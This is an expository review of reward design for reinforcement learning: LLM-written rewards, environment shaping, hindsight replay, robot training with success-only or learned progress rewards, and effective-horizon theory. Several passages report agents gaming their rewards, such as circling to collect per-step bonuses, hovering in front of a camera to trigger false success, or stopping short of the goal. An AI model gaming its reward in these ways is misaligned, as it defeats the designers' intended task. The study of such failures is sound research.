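Since about 2023, researchers have asked language models to write reward functions in code. Systems such as Eureka generate hundreds of candidates, train an agent on each and keep the best. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why individual candidates fail. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rewards for reaching a goal. For each task, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, write a reward function from a description, then trained an agent on it with PPO for 3,000 attempts.

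The table gives the average success rate over ten runs. In the "refined" column, the language model could revise its reward up to three times after short trial runs, guided by automatic warnings.

| Task | Success reward only | One attempt by the model | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
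| LavaGap: cross a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: move a ball, then use a key | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The extra rewards helped most on the first two tasks, where agents rarely succeeded without them. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents already succeeded fairly often, and every form of shaping gave a lower average than the success reward alone. None of the rewards worked on the last task.

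Success on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across runs. This is close to the maximum for that average, so most rewards either taught the task or failed. Wang and colleagues then trained agents on five of these rewards, with five random seeds each. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward, although the uncertainty range extended down to 66%.

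They found two recurring faults. The first was misunderstanding the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. The second, which they call reward flooding, is the one that agents gamed. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles, as the bicycle had, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

### What the warnings catch

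The main automatic warning fires when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This catches the circling agent, which passes 0.5 after about 25 steps forward. But it can also fire when an agent is making real progress. If a reward gives 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door, an agent that does both but hasn't yet found the goal will trigger the warning. When Wang and colleagues removed this warning in a test with three runs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They conclude that the warning had probably led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

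The warning did worse on simulated running and hopping, which have no success signal. The recorded success rate was always 0 and the reward was around 2,000, so the warning fired in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the agents. A test for gaming, like Booth and colleagues' advice to define two rewards, works only where the designer can measure success separately.

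A second warning fires when both the reward and the success rate are below 0.1, which suggests that the shaping is too weak. Removing this warning lowered success on DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 64% in the same small test. A third warning, for stalled learning, never fired because it needed more than 1,000 trial attempts and the trial runs had only 500.

Most of the warnings' benefit on KeyCorridor seems to come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong. When the model tried again with only the success rate and average reward, success was 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised this to 70.7%. With the full warnings it was 86.7%, but the difference between the last two results is well within the noise.

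In a stricter experiment that supports this reading, Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the environment and the list of mistakes from the start. On DoorKey-8×8, first attempts averaged 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 91% for Claude Opus 5 and over 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refinement changed the average by between −6 and +16 points across the three models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. All of these experiments used PPO, so the rewards may not suit another algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found with rewards that people had tuned.

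### Paying once or repeatedly

Wang and colleagues recommend caution with any bonus that an agent can collect on every step, since it can make a longer attempt more valuable than a finished one. A bonus paid once per attempt, such as for picking up the key, is safer. Suppose success is worth 1, there is no discounting, and a milestone earns b at most once. Then

expected return = P(success) + b × P(milestone).

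Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and a one-time bonus of b for reaching a milestone. Because the bonus adds at most b, the best policy under this reward has a success rate at most b below the highest possible. With a bonus of 0.1, the loss is at most ten percentage points. There is no loss if success requires the milestone and some policy always succeeds, because only a policy that always succeeds can earn the maximum of 1 + b. If the agent can collect the bonus on each of T steps, the limit on the loss is b × T. At 0.02 per step, that limit reaches 1 after 50 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

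The guarantee covers only the best policy, and an agent may settle on a worse one. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents in small grid worlds with a reward of 100 for completing a task. In one version, the agents also earned 1 the first time they picked up a useful object and lost 100 if they dropped it. One agent was supposed to pick up an axe and catch a deer, but it picked up the axe and then stood still until time ran out. The penalty for dropping the axe was as large as the reward for catching a deer, so the agent may have learned to stand still to avoid the risk of dropping it.

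Another agent had to combine wood and metal into an axe. It repeatedly picked up and dropped the metal until the attempt ended. Co-Reyes and colleagues blame the bias in the reward for both failures. But the repeated pick-ups earned no reward, so the second agent may simply not have learned the next stage.

### Changing the environment

Co-Reyes and colleagues proposed leaving the reward unchanged and making the training environment easier at first, which they call environment shaping. In the hunting task, deer normally run away from the agent. The designers added some that walked toward it, so that an agent moving almost at random would catch a few and learn that deer are worth catching. Once the agent had eaten the easy deer, only the difficult ones were left. In the factory task, other workers carrying wood and metal were more likely to approach the agent early on. Each agent lived one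 long life, without being moved back to a starting position after each success. The designers then tested the agents in the original environment.

They explain the benefit with an estimate similar to the lock example. If a task has k stages, each needing at least H correct choices among A actions, the difficulty of finding the reward by chance grows roughly as A^(kH). If the environment lets the agent learn one stage at a time, starting from the last, the difficulty is about k × A^H. With six actions, three stages and three choices per stage, the first figure is about 10 million and the second is 648.

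The measured gain was much smaller. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took an average of 908 steps to reach its first reward without environment shaping and 407 with it. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 480 and 223 steps. Agents trained with environment shaping also performed better in the original environment on all the tasks, with the clearest advantage over reward shaping in hunting and the factory. In a version with walls, a distance-based reward left the agent stuck in corners, but environment shaping did not.

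The paper's more striking results come from what Co-Reyes and colleagues call dynamism, which means making the environment more random without making it more helpful. In the salad-making task, agents trained in a static environment solved none of the test tasks without resets and 12% with them. They report that agents trained in the more random environment solved 70% without resets and 95% with them. The random changes seem to have moved things around enough to keep agents from getting stuck in one corner. In the factory, a random agent took 657 steps to get its first reward, so dynamism helped less with the first success than environment shaping did. Too much randomness also hurt, with a 0.5 probability of change per step giving worse results than 0.1.

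Environment shaping takes as much knowledge of the task as reward shaping, since someone has to know that deer matter and that the agent needs an axe to hunt them. But a mistake is less likely to reward the agent for the wrong thing, because the reward still comes only with a completed task. An agent could still learn habits that work only in the easier world, such as waiting for deer to come to it. This is why the help has to end before training does, and why Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. A designer can make deer walk toward the agent in simulation, but has fewer ways to change the environment of a physical robot.

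## Robots trained on success or failure, 2017–2026

A physical robot practises in real time and can't return to a saved state, so it can't wait as long as a game-playing agent can for a first success by chance. Researchers training robot arms with only a success-or-failure signal have therefore looked for ways for the arms to learn more from each attempt, at first mostly in simulation.

### Learning from a miss

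*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method developed at OpenAI for tasks with many possible goals, such as moving a box to any given point on a table. The policy and the Q-function both receive the goal as an input, along with the state. The paper explains the method with the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right but still learns how to hit a net further to the right.

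The agent keeps its past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from them. When an attempt misses its goal, the agent stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal. It recalculates the rewards for the second copy, which counts the attempt as a success. The second copy is valid experience because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the box moves. The learning method has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning meets this requirement. The basic policy gradient doesn't, although *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts the idea of replacing the goal to policy gradients.

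In the first test, the state is a row of n bits and each action flips one of them. The agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and its reward is −1 for every step until the rows match. Suppose it starts at 0000 with the target 1111, flips the first and third bits, and ends at 1010. It has failed to reach 1111, but both flips were right for the target 1010. From many such examples, the network can learn to flip any bit that differs from the target, whatever the target is.

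A deep Q-network solved this task only up to 13 bits, where there are 8,192 possible rows. With hindsight, it solved the task up to 50 bits, where there are over 10^15. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because the agent already sees plenty of new rows and there are too many to search. *Hindsight policy gradients* reports a similar pattern in a separate test, where the methods without hindsight learned well at 8 bits but did no better than chance at 16.

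Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a point on a table, hitting a puck so it slides to a point out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 on each step when the object was away from its target and 0 when it was there. They used DDPG, which resembles Q-learning but also trains a policy to choose continuous movements. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and with a count-based exploration bonus it made some progress on sliding only. With hindsight experience replay, it solved all three almost perfectly. The best version stored each step with four or eight extra goals, all places the object reached later in the same attempt.

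On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in the observed positions, it succeeded in all 5.

For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues also started half of the training attempts with the box already in the arm's grip. Hindsight can only use places the box has reached as goals, so an arm that never grasps the box learns only about goals on the table. They later found that the arm could learn without this help if some of its assigned goals were on the table and others in the air.

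### Why distance rewards did worse

They also replaced the success signal with rewards of the form

reward = λd^p − d′^p,

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the step, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. None of these rewards taught the arm any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight. Rescaling the distances, or adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the object, didn't help either.

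Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a distance reward measures something different from success. For pushing, success meant that the box ended within 7 cm of the target. The best distance reward was minus the squared distance, which increases about four times as much when the box moves from 30 cm away to 28 cm as when it moves from 8 cm to 6 cm, although only the second move turns a failure into a success.

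The second explanation is that a distance reward punishes clumsy attempts. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target, and an untrained push is equally likely to move it 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away. If the reward is the negative squared distance in metres, leaving the box alone earns −0.04 per step. Pushing it earns −0.01 or −0.09, an average of −0.05, so the arm does better by not touching it. The arms learned to do this in some of the experiments. A bad push doesn't lower the binary reward, because the box was already away from its target.

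This evidence counts more against simple distance rewards than against shaping in general. The distance rewards replaced the success signal instead of adding to it, and Popov and colleagues did teach an arm to stack bricks with their more elaborate reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every task has some shaped reward that makes it easy, but say finding it may take nearly as much knowledge as programming the robot directly.

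### Practising other tasks

*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) introduced Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), which has a robot arm practise simple tasks alongside the main one, such as touching a block, moving it, or bringing it close to another block in the camera image. Each task has its own sparse reward and its own policy. A scheduler selects which policy controls the arm at the start of each attempt and again halfway through. Every policy learns from all the stored experience, including steps taken while other policies controlled the arm.

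For example, the scheduler might run "move the block" for the first half of an attempt and "stack" for the second. The stacking policy then starts with the gripper close to the block, where a lucky grasp is much more likely.

The extra rewards help produce experience but are never part of the stacking policy's own reward. If Randløv and Alstrøm had used this method, a policy rewarded for riding toward the goal might still have gone in circles, but a second policy, rewarded only for arriving, could have learned from those rides without any reason to copy the circling.

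In simulation, SAC-X learned to stack two blocks in all five runs, while DDPG never learned the task. Riedmiller and colleagues also tried a version that learned the extra tasks but always let the stacking policy control the arm. It learned later and less reliably, so the benefit came largely from carrying out the extra tasks. With a scheduler that chose tasks at random, stacking took about 5,000 attempts on each of 36 simulated arms. At 18 seconds per attempt, that is about 37 days of practice for a single arm. A second scheduler favoured the choices that had led to the most stacking reward in the last 50 attempts, and learned faster. On a harder task, putting two blocks into a box with a lid, only the agent using this second scheduler got both blocks in.

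Riedmiller and colleagues then trained a real arm to lift a block. They estimated that learning to control all nine joints would take several days of non-stop practice, so they reduced the controls to four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the fingers. The three extra rewards were for opening the fingers, closing them and being near the block. The arm learned to lift after about 1,200 attempts, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of its roughly 50 test trials.

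The designer still has to choose the extra tasks. The same set worked for stacking blocks and a banana-shaped object, whereas a shaped reward would have had to be retuned for the new shape. But the box task needed a new extra task, bringing each object above the box.

### Demonstrations and corrections

A person can also show the robot its first success. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and combined them with DDPG and hindsight. For every 1,024 steps of its own experience, the agent also learned from 128 demonstration steps. An extra training term pulled its policy toward the demonstrator's actions, except where the Q-function rated the agent's own action higher, so the agent could outperform the demonstrator. In some runs, they also started attempts from states in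 the demonstrations, as Salimans and Chen did a year later with Montezuma's Revenge.

With demonstrations, the arm learned pushing about four times as fast as with hindsight alone, and sliding about twice as fast. It also learned to lift a box without a head start, which it never did with hindsight alone. Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations succeeded, but hindsight turned the others into successes at different goals.

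The harder test was to build a tower in simulation. The table shows success rates for towers of two to six blocks. The first reward gave credit only when every block was in place, and the second also gave credit for each block. A dash marks an unreported result.

| Tower and reward | Demonstrations + hindsight | Same, with starts from demonstrations | Imitation only | Hindsight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
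| 2 blocks, whole tower | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, whole tower | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, whole tower | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, per block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, per block | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, per block | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning alone worked for stacking three blocks, but combining them almost always did. The results for taller towers are less certain because Nair and colleagues ran each method only twice each for four and five blocks and once for six.

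With the per-block reward but without the term that pulled the policy toward the demonstrator's actions, the arm stacked one more block and then stopped. Adding another risked knocking over a block that was already earning reward. Popov's arm had earlier held on to its brick for a similar reason.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley trained real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, and the arm earned a positive reward only when the classifier detected success. Training began with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person then watched the arm and could take over with a hand controller when it went wrong. These corrections became training data, and the team found them crucial on the harder tasks.

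The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. On almost all of them, the arms reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Compared with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, the success rate was about twice as high on average and the arms worked 1.8 times as fast. The speed makes sense because discounting favours earlier success, while imitation alone does not reward working faster than the teacher. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses a similar method of 20 demonstrations followed by human corrections.

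When a classifier determines the reward, its errors become errors in the reward. If a classifier wrongly reported success in 1% of images, and the errors were independent, an attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. An arm could also learn to cause false successes, as the simulated hand did when it hovered in front of the camera.

### One reaching task, three rewards

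Vasan and colleagues asked whether a robot could learn from a sparse reward without any of this help. They compared three rewards for the same simulated task, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target and stay there:

- The guiding reward is minus the distance to the target, or 1 when the fingertip is inside it.
- The contact reward is 1 on each step inside the target and 0 otherwise.
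- The minimum-time reward is −1 on every step until the fingertip reaches the target and nearly stops, which ends the attempt.

The first two give the agent a fixed 1,000 steps. With the minimum-time reward, the arm moves to a new starting position whenever it runs out of time, but the target stays where it is and the attempt continues. The reset time also counts against the agent. If the limit is 100 steps and a reset takes 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385.

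The minimum-time reward may look very different from a success-only reward, but it ranks policies in the same order if the designer discounts both. With γ = 0.99, an agent that arrives after T steps earns

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = 100γ^T − 100.

A success-only reward of 1 after T steps gives a return of γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step gives a return of 100γ^T − 100. As with the penalty per choice in the lock, using the step penalty instead is safe only because the attempt can end only at the goal.

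Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, followed closely by those with the contact reward. The agents with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly, and their progress varied more between runs, but their final policies were better. They reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard version, they also earned more guiding reward than the agents trained with that reward.

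The tasks differ in more than their rewards, though. Only the minimum-time task requires the arm to nearly stop, which the other agents had trouble doing when Vasan and colleagues tested them on that task. The minimum-time task also gives more practice at reaching, because an agent that gets to the target in 50 steps can reach 20 targets in 1,000 steps, while an agent with either of the other rewards reaches one and stays there. These differences may partly explain the better final policies.

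### Ten chance successes in 20,000 steps

Vasan and colleagues found that they could predict whether an agent would learn by letting its untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and counting how often it reached the goal. Their rule of thumb is that an average of 10 hits is enough for the agent to learn.

They justify the number by how the agent learns. Ten hits in 20,000 steps is one in 2,000. The agent learns from batches of 256 stored steps, so about one batch in eight contains a hit. The replay buffer holds 100,000 steps, and therefore at least 50 hits. A robot takes at most about 35 minutes to collect 20,000 steps, so a designer can check the number before starting a long training run.

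The number of times the arm hits the target depends on the time limit for each try. A longer limit gives the arm more time to reach the target, but also leaves it stuck for longer when it has moved somewhere unhelpful. One real arm averaged 12.6 hits with a limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. Roughly a quarter of the tries succeeded at 30 seconds, compared with about 5% at 3 seconds, but there were far fewer tries. A designer who looked only at the success rate per try would have picked the wrong limit. With the minimum-time reward, the time limit is not part of the task, so the designer can change it without changing what counts as a good policy.

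In simulation, Vasan and colleagues varied the time limit on several tasks, with 30 runs each, and found that agents that reached the goal by chance more often learned better. They also trained four real robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward, starting from random movement, with five runs each.

| Robot and task | Time limit | Chance hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of experience |
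|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | 3 s / 6 s / 30 s | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm: reach a red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

All four learned their tasks. The hours exclude resets and battery charging, which may be why the paper's summary gives two to three hours. The figure for the Franka arm also looks too high, since 60,000 steps at 25 per second take only 40 minutes.

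Robots with at least 10 hits learned, which supports the rule. But the three robots with a single time limit were all above that threshold, so they don't show what happens below it. The gain in quality was also smaller outside simulation. On the two real arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward, though they stayed on the target longer.

These are all reaching tasks, where random movement sometimes succeeds. An arm that has to grasp a block and stack it would almost never succeed 10 times by chance in 20,000 steps, even with a better time limit.

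### Starting from a pretrained policy

Since about 2024, many researchers have started instead from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learns by imitating human demonstrations, sometimes tens of thousands of hours of them. One widely used example is π₀, from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model often succeeds in some of its attempts at a new task, which gives reinforcement learning successes to learn from.

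*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, reports that DSRL raised the success rate of the robot model π₀ from about 20% to nearly 100% with only 10,000 samples. π₀ produces each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. DSRL leaves the model unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to success. At a success rate of 20%, the first success takes five attempts on average.

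Other methods also use only the outcome as the reward. In *RL Token* (2026), a person labels the end of each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot receives a reward of 1 or 0. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) also gives one binary reward per attempt. The review describes iRe-VLA, which alternates reinforcement learning on success or failure with imitation of expert data and the robot's own successful attempts.

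Pretraining helps more with exploration than with credit assignment. A pretrained robot succeeds often enough to learn, but it still has to work out from one label at the end which of its hundreds of movements mattered. Researchers have therefore tried adding rewards for progress again, which a trained model now computes from camera images.

### Learned progress rewards

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a model that takes two images and a written goal and estimates how much progress the robot made between the images. It also signals when the task is done. With this reward, the success rate on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. This gain is measured against the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much a success-only reward would have achieved.

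In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress from 0 to 1 at every moment of an attempt. They used about 27,000 attempts, including simulated collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best other model they tested. When they left failed attempts out of the training data, the error rose to 0.131. An agent fails often early in training, so that is when a progress model trained only on successes is least reliable and most needed.

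The researchers used DSRL to improve π₀ on two real tasks, with and without the progress score. With the score, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, with 10 trials behind each figure. Combined, that is 15 successes in 20 compared with 10 in 20, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five. In simulation, with 500 trials per test, they describe the results with the score as competitive with or better than those with the success signal alone.

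Whether the arm could gain by stopping just short of the goal depended on how the rewards were combined. On the real arm, each step before success earned −1 plus the progress score, so an arm that hovered at a score of 0.9 would lose 0.1 on every step and do better to finish. In simulation, each step added a small multiple of the score to the success reward, and these additions totaled at most about 1 per attempt. An arm that hovered at 0.9 for a whole attempt could then earn nearly 0.9. An arm that could finish reliably would still earn more by finishing, but one that often failed at the last step might earn more by hovering.

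Fang and colleagues measured success separately from the learned reward, so an arm that collected progress scores without finishing the task would have had a low success rate. They did not search for failed attempts that received high learned rewards, which would be a more direct test.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use potential-based shaping to guard against the agent gaming its reward. Their system, FLORA, learns a potential from five demonstrations. It tracks the 3D positions of points on the gripper, the object and the target, and a language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score. A separate search tunes the numbers in the program.

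Tests on real arms consisted of 20 trials after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training. The table shows the number of successes at each point. ReWiND is a neural reward model trained on the same demonstrations and a large collection of robot data.

| Task | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
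| Unscrew a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

These gains over the success signal are much larger than those Fang and colleagues reported, probably because Xu and colleagues' arms did not start from a pretrained policy. Luo and colleagues used the same learning algorithm with a success-only reward and reached near-perfect success on comparably difficult tasks, but this took 20 to 30 demonstrations, human corrections and up to 2.5 hours. Xu and colleagues gave their arms five demonstrations for the first two tasks and 20 for the bulb. Their progress reward may therefore avoid much of the human help and time that a success-only reward needs.

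They also checked whether the reward separated good attempts from bad ones. In simulation, they ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts by reward and compared the order with that of the simulator's own reward. The correlation was 0.80 for FLORA and 0.53 for the best alternative. When they replaced the program with a neural network, the network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better, but the correlation fell to 0.60. This check is useful before training, but it can miss loopholes that an agent could find, because none of the bad attempts came from an agent trying to maximize the reward.

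Xu and colleagues claim that their design eliminates reward hacking because it is a form of potential-based shaping. But they also changed the shaping so that a last-moment failure would not cancel the reward for earlier progress. They added a bonus for each new level of progress, which the arm keeps even if it later drops the object.

The fix and the guarantee are hard to combine. If the bonuses also cancel when the attempt ends, the original weakness returns. If the arm keeps them, the best policy may change, as it did with the two bicycle routes, though any harm is limited because each level gives its bonus only once. The guarantee also assumes that the success signal is correct, and in these tests the signal came from a classifier.

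## Theories of when a success-only reward can be learned, 2022–2024

Vasan and colleagues found their threshold of ten chance hits by experiment. Other researchers have tried to calculate how much experience an agent needs before it can learn from a given reward. They also wanted to explain why standard algorithms often succeed at long tasks even though they explore almost at random, which should make them fail.

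### The worst case

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose an agent in such an environment chooses among A actions at each of T steps, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and only one sequence earns a reward. Each failed attempt then rules out only one of the A^T possible sequences.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm, some task of this kind takes about T × A^T/2 steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy, where A is the number of actions and T is the number of steps in an episode. With 3 actions and 20 steps, that is about 35 billion steps in total. Trying the action sequences in random order takes about the same number, so no algorithm does better in the worst case. The lock was easier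 for a careful learner, because a jam ruled out every combination that began the same way.

Real tasks are often far easier to learn than the worst case. Learning the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has 3 actions, could take about 10^25 steps of play in the worst case, but PPO and DQN both found the best policy in under 1.5 million.

### Planning with random play

To explain the difference, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan analysed a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses the actions of an attempt one at a time:

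1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, run m attempts that repeat the actions chosen so far, carry out the sequence, and then act at random until the end. Average the m returns.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next step.

There are T actions to choose, each choice takes A^k × m attempts, and each attempt lasts T steps, so the total cost is T²A^k m. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, this can be written as

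cost = T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m.

H, the effective horizon, is the smallest value that any choice of k gives when m is just large enough for GORP to find the best policy at least half the time. In a task with 3 actions, if k is 1 and m is 9, H is 1 + log₃ 9 = 3, and GORP needs 20² × 3³ = 10,800 steps for a 20-step task. Each increase of 1 in H triples that number.

### Three ways to pay for the same task

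Laidlaw and colleagues calculate H for several reward patterns. An example is a task with 3 possible actions at each of 20 steps, where only one sequence of actions is correct.

With a success-only reward, an attempt that starts with the right action and continues at random has a 1 in 3^19 chance of success, or about 1 in 1.2 billion, while an attempt that starts with a wrong action never succeeds. To tell the actions apart, GORP needs m to be around 3^19, which makes H about 20, the full length of the task. GORP then takes about 1.4 trillion steps, more than trying the sequences in random order.

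If the agent instead earns 1 for each right action until its first mistake, an attempt that starts with the right action earns at least 1, and one that starts with a wrong action earns 0. One attempt per action is enough, so H is 1 and learning takes 1,200 steps.

In the third version, the agent earns the same total as in the second but receives all of it at the end, so it waits 20 steps for any feedback. H is still 1 because GORP uses only the total return of each attempt, and those totals are unchanged.

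The first version is therefore hard more because its reward is all-or-nothing than because the reward is delayed. If one attempt goes wrong at step 3 and another at step 19, the graded reward gives them 2 and 18, however late it arrives, while the success-only reward gives both 0. Delay can still slow a Q-learner, and a graded reward can misrank imperfect policies, as it does in the lock.

For tasks where one attempt per action isn't enough, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general bound. Leaving out a small logarithmic term, and assuming that no reward is negative, it is

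H ≤ k + log_A (Q × V* / Δ²).

Here Q is the value of an action when the agent plays at random after k planned actions, V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and Δ is the gap between the best action's Q and the next best. The designer uses the least favourable state on the best route. The smaller the gap, the more attempts GORP needs to distinguish it from noise. For Freeway, the bound gives an H of at most 10.2, or up to about 180 million steps. That is over 100 times as many as PPO and DQN needed, but far fewer than 10^25.

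### Why a success-only reward needs no lookahead

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that GORP never needs to plan more than one action ahead in deterministic environments with success-only rewards. After an action, random play has some chance of reaching the goal if the goal is still within reach and no chance otherwise, so a single success proves that the action was right.

Other rewards don't have this property. Suppose one first action gives an immediate reward of 0.75 and nothing afterwards, while the only way to get a reward of 1 is to take a specific sequence of T actions. Random play almost always earns more by taking the immediate reward, so GORP takes it unless it plans all T steps. The same problem arose in Pitfall, where standing still looked better than searching for treasure.

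With a success-only reward, the whole difficulty is in m, the number of attempts per action. Let p be the lowest chance that random play reaches the goal from any point where the goal is still within reach. The chance that m attempts all miss is at most e^(−mp). Setting m to ln(2T)/p makes this at most 1/(2T), so over all T choices GORP goes wrong at most half the time. This gives

H ≤ 1 + log_A (ln(2T)/p).

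In a 100-step task, m comes to 5.3/p, so GORP needs enough trials of each action to produce about five chance successes on average. This is loosely similar to the rule of ten chance hits.

The formula can be very pessimistic because p describes the least favourable moment. In a small empty grid world from MiniGrid, p is about 1/729, the chance of making six exact moves in a row. Moments this unfavourable presumably come when time has nearly run out, and an agent that has played well has usually reached the goal before then. The formula gives an H of 8.5, or about 116 million steps, while a more careful calculation by Laidlaw and colleagues gives less than 1.64, or about 60,000 steps.

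### The test on 155 environments

Theorists can rarely check such formulas on real benchmarks because the calculation requires a complete table of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables for 155 deterministic environments, a collection they call BRIDGE. It has 67 Atari tasks, 55 levels from the Procgen games, and 33 MiniGrid tasks. The researchers kept the tables manageable by cutting the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps, though some tables still have tens of millions of states. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge lasts 15 steps, or about six seconds of play.

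They then trained PPO and DQN for 5 million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under random play. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51. Random play is a very poor policy, so it is surprising that this rule works so often. Many benchmarks are apparently easy in that a better move also improves the prospects of an agent that plays randomly afterwards.

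The table compares the effective horizon with other bounds. The correlation measures how well each bound ranks the solved tasks by the number of steps the algorithm needed. The error factor is how far the bound typically was from the true number of steps. The last column shows how often a cutoff on the bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve the task. Each cell gives the figure for PPO, then DQN.

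| Bound | Correlation | Error factor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24, 0.15 | 72 billion, 55 billion | 63%, 76% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35, 0.27 | 6.3 million, 3.9 million | 72%, 85% |
| Lookahead that ignores later rewards | 0.69, 0.58 | 110,000, 80,000 | 75%, 85% |
| Systematic exploration: states × actions × steps | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 67%, 77% |
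| Effective horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 86%, 86% |

The effective horizon ranked the tasks about as well as PPO's and DQN's results ranked each other's, which had a correlation of 0.77. The last column is less impressive because always guessing that the algorithm solves the task would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, two other bounds also did almost as well as the effective horizon.

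Systematic exploration has the smallest error factors but ranks the tasks badly, probably because PPO and DQN don't explore systematically. The effective horizon mainly measures how hard a task is for an agent that explores randomly. The lock has an effective horizon of about 20, but a Q-learner with optimistic starting values opens it within 41 attempts.

### Shaping and pretrained starts

A useful theory should also predict when reward shaping will help. Laidlaw and colleagues started with the 33 MiniGrid tasks, which all have success-only rewards, and made 77 versions with shaped rewards. The shaping potentials were the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up. They then compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

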